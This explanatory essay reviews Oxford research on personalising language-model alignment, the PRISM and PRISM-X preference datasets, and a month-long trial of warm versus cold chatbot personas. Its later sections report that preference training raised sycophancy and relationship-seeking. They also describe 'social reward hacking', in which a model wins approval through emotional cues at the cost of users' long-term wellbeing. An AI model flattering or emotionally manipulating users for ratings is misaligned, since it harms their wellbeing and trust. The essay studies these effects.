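People who share a language and a country still disagree about religion, politics and manners, so even a model that matched a country's average opinions would suit many of its citizens badly. Developers have mostly trained one model on pooled human feedback and given it to everyone, so if most raters like long, cheerful answers, every user gets them.

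Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) report in *Personalisation within bounds* that developers typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 paid online workers, mostly in the US. Five contractors supplied half of the feedback for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. About 20 workers supplied 80% of the feedback for one of Anthropic's early models. The researchers call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". The phrase is a little unfair to the workers, since many of them were following a developer's guidelines on what counts as a good answer.

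Hannah Rose Kirk led this work as a doctoral student at the OII and is first author of all the main studies described below. Hale is last or joint last author of each, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. Bertie Vidgen, who co-supervised Kirk's doctorate, also co-authored them all.

### Personalisation and its limits

One way to deal with disagreement is personalisation, which means adapting a model's behaviour to one user, through the prompt or through training, rather than looking for a single set of preferences. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) examines this approach. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next word from the probabilities *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₍<ₜ₎), where *w*ₜ is the next word and *w*₍<ₜ₎ is all the words before it. In a personalised model, the probabilities also depend on the user, *U*ᵢ,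 and become *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₍<ₜ₎, *U*ᵢ). The researchers compare the standard model to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build, and the personalised model to a bespoke one.

For example, when someone asked WebGPT what a wedding looks like, it answered mainly from Western and American customs. A personalised model could start from the user's own culture. The researchers' main argument is that such benefits are hard to separate from risks:

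- A model that is more useful to someone may also make them more dependent on it.
- A model that respects a person's values may reinforce their biases.
- A model that seems more sympathetic may lead people to reveal private information or become unhealthily attached.

Personalisation could give more people a say in how models behave, but it could also leave society with less common ground. The people whom the standard model serves worst would have to do the most work to correct it.

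The researchers therefore propose limits at three levels, where a lower level cannot override a higher one:

1. Laws forbid some uses outright, such as personalising a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide.
2. Companies set their own limits on behaviour that is legal but contested. One might allow "anti-woke" jokes and another forbid them.
3. Users choose everything else, such as the reading level and style of the answers.

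The researchers object that a few developers decide how models behave, but companies would still decide at the second level, where most political and moral disagreements fall. Users could switch to a company with different rules, if one exists. The researchers leave open who should set the limits. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale conceived the paper, Kirk and Vidgen wrote it, and Paul Röttger helped revise it.

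### PRISM: who gave which rating

Researchers need to know who gave each rating to find out how much raters disagree, but most feedback datasets leave this out. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who described themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Nearly all of them then took part in a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Vidgen and Hale are joint last authors.

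Each participant wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four unnamed models by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected the most disagreement. A pseudonymous code links each rating to the participant's profile, so other researchers can compare groups or follow one person's choices.

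In one of the paper's three case studies, the researchers tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample designed to represent the US population. They treated the model each group rated highest on average as that group's choice, then calculated how well it suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 White people chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than the choices of mixed groups of the same size, but suited people who were not White less well.

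The most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of its comparisons, usually against three others. The researchers conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. This is probably true, but the 45% figure is weak evidence for it, because participants asked different questions and someone choosing between four similar answers might choose differently on another day. Better evidence comes from participants who asked almost the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people opened with some version of "Does God exist?", and people in groups like this still differed in which answers they preferred.

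PRISM is much more varied than earlier datasets, but it is still skewed. Two-fifths of the participants came from the British and American samples. An earlier version of the paper, *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), reports that 64.6% of participants were White. Everyone spoke English and worked through the same online platform, so the ratings are a poor guide to the preferences of people who speak no English. Meta funded the project through a grant, and several companies whose models were included provided access or credits, though Oxford researchers led the data collection and analysis.

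### PRISM-X: does individual training help?

The profiles also let the researchers test personalised models on the people who supplied the ratings. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, returned in September 2025. In each of four rounds, a participant sent one opening message to four models without knowing which was which, chose a favourite reply, then talked to all four.

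| Model | How the researchers adapted it | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | Trained on PRISM ratings, with settings learned for each person | 31.8% |
| Pooled training | Trained on the same ratings, with no information about who gave them | 28.5% |
| Generic | Not adapted | 22.0% |
| Personalised prompting | Given a written description of the user, with no further training | 17.7% |

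The first two models used preference fine-tuning, which is further training that makes a model more likely to give the responses people preferred. For a message *x* where someone preferred response *y*₁ to response *y*₂, the pooled version adjusts the model to make this quantity smaller:

−log *σ*( *β* log [*π*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*₂ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₂ | *x*)] ).

Here *π* is a response's probability under the model in training, and *π*₀ is its probability under the original model. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and *σ* gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, with *β* = 1, *σ* gives 0.8 and the whole quantity falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

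The personalised version also learns a short code for each person and places it in front of their messages. Each code mixes a shared set of components in different proportions, so people with similar tastes can have similar codes. Part of the training uses a generic code, which lets the model serve people it has no ratings from.

Both kinds of training clearly beat the generic model, but individual training added little to pooled training. The difference between the two in first choices was borderline (*p* = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After full conversations, participants rated the individually trained model 5.8 points above the generic one on a 100-point scale, but only 1.5 points above the pooled one. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what a varied group of people liked.

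*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper by another group, argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. In PRISM-X, however, a pooled model did nearly as well as one trained for each person, which complicates the case for personalisation. But the pooled model had learned from these same participants' ratings, so it may already have suited them unusually well if they raised the same subjects as two years earlier.

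Both trained versions started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Commercial chatbots usually personalise through prompts and use much more capable models, so the poor result for prompting may not apply to them. The prompted models also gave the shortest first replies and the trained models the longest, and each additional 100 characters raised by 57% the odds that a participant would choose a reply. After the researchers allowed for length, the personally trained model kept a clear advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model lost more of its lead.

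Training also changed how the models behaved towards people. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool). Preference fine-tuning, which trained the models on ratings, raised sycophancy by 0.5 points and relationship-seeking by 0.6. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either, even after the researchers allowed for length, though specific and relevant content mattered more.

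Many developers of personalised models test them on simulated users, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to play each participant, using that person's profile. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models much as the real participants did, but they were poor at predicting individual preferences. They identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when they read that person's actual conversations and 32% when they held their own, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, which is a more realistic target than 100%.

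The simulated users also had habits that real people lacked. In their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position 7%, although the order was random. They rarely raised subjects such as abortion or Israel and Palestine. GPT-4o is now old and the researchers used a simple method, so better simulations are possible. But a developer who relied on simulations like these could choose the right model for users on average and still misjudge the individual preferences that personalisation is meant to serve.

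### The argument for socioaffective alignment

By the usual standard, a model that gives people the flattery they enjoy is well aligned. A year before PRISM-X, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argued that this standard is too narrow. Socioaffective alignment is alignment judged by how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological relationship it forms with its user. Kirk wrote the paper with Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford's psychology department, Vidgen and Hale. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

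1. Developers usually assume that people's preferences are stable and exist before they use an AI system. The system only has to learn these preferences and satisfy them.
2. People form what feel to them like relationships with AI systems. Memory and the ability to act for the user strengthen this feeling, because they make the system harder to replace. The effect on the user does not depend on whether the system feels anything in return.
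3. Relationships change what people want and how they judge things. For example, people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to.
4. A system can therefore win approval by changing its user as well as by serving them, so satisfying the user's current preferences is not enough.

The researchers call the harmful version "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds an unintended way to score well, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, it uses emotional cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the person's long-term wellbeing. Training a system on approval could be enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it.

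The argument needs one more step, because friends, teachers and books also change what people want, and most of those changes are welcome. To separate good influence from bad, the researchers turn to Basic Psychological Needs Theory, which holds that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness. They link each need to a dilemma within one person:

- **Present and future selves (competence).** A student may want an essay finished tonight but also want to be able to write one next year.
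- **Self and system (autonomy).** Someone may welcome advice from an assistant that knows them well, yet find it hard to tell which of their choices are still their own.
- **AI and human company (relatedness).** A companion that is always patient may relieve loneliness but leave its user less willing to put up with other people.

An obvious objection is that someone must then decide which preferences count. If an assistant refuses to write the student's essay, its developer has probably decided that learning matters more than sleep. Developers would have even more power than under pooled feedback, because they would also be judging what people ought to want.

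The researchers would leave the judgement with the user as far as possible. An assistant could encourage long-term goals with information and sound arguments, "if this is sought by the user". Developers could also build tools that help people notice patterns they would not "reflectively endorse", meaning those they would reject if they saw them clearly. This works well for a student who earlier asked to be made to practise, but less well for someone happily attached to an AI companion, because the relationship may already have shaped their reflections. The researchers accept that autonomy is hard to put into practice, and that nobody has a reliable way to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence.

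### What happens over a month

PRISM-X supports one part of this argument, that people reward flattery and friendliness in quick ratings and that training then increases both. It does not show that relationships with AI change what people want. Of the returning participants, 92% still agreed with what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. This is only mild evidence against the third premise, because people tend to agree with their own words, and someone could easily become emotionally attached to an AI and still want accurate answers in general.

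Testing that premise requires people to use different models for longer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a larger Llama model. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Hale shares last authorship with Vidgen and Summerfield.

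The five versions differed in how relationship-seeking their behaviour was. The researchers found a "steering vector", a list of numbers that represents this behaviour inside the model, multiplied it by *λ* and added it to the model's internal state. At *λ* = 1 the model's replies were very warm and included claims of personal experiences, at *λ* = 0 they were normal, and at *λ* = −1 they were cold and formal. Unlike a written instruction, the vector let the researchers change the strength of the behaviour in small steps, and participants could not easily override it with their messages.

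At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Over the same month, sadness at the end of conversations rose faster among people using the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the trial, their wish for future AI companionship was also about 6 points stronger than the other group's. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the type of model made no clear difference to this wish a month later. The most appealing setting was a moderate one, *λ* = 0.5, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

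Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that a model's manner can change what people want from AI. The evidence of harm is weaker. Relationship-seeking models had no discernible effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when some sadness seems natural because participants were about to lose access. The researchers scheduled the conversations and kept them short, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to an AI companion for hours every night.

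The trial also suggests a fairly simple solution to part of the problem. Developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking model has its greatest advantage. Asking the same people again a month later would give a more accurate picture without overruling anyone's preferences. For the 23% of participants who grew sadder at parting from their model while liking it less, a later rating would record the drop in enjoyment, but someone would still have to decide whether to give them more of the model. The researchers estimate that a relationship-seeking model produced one additional person like this for every 23 who used it instead of a relationship-avoiding one.
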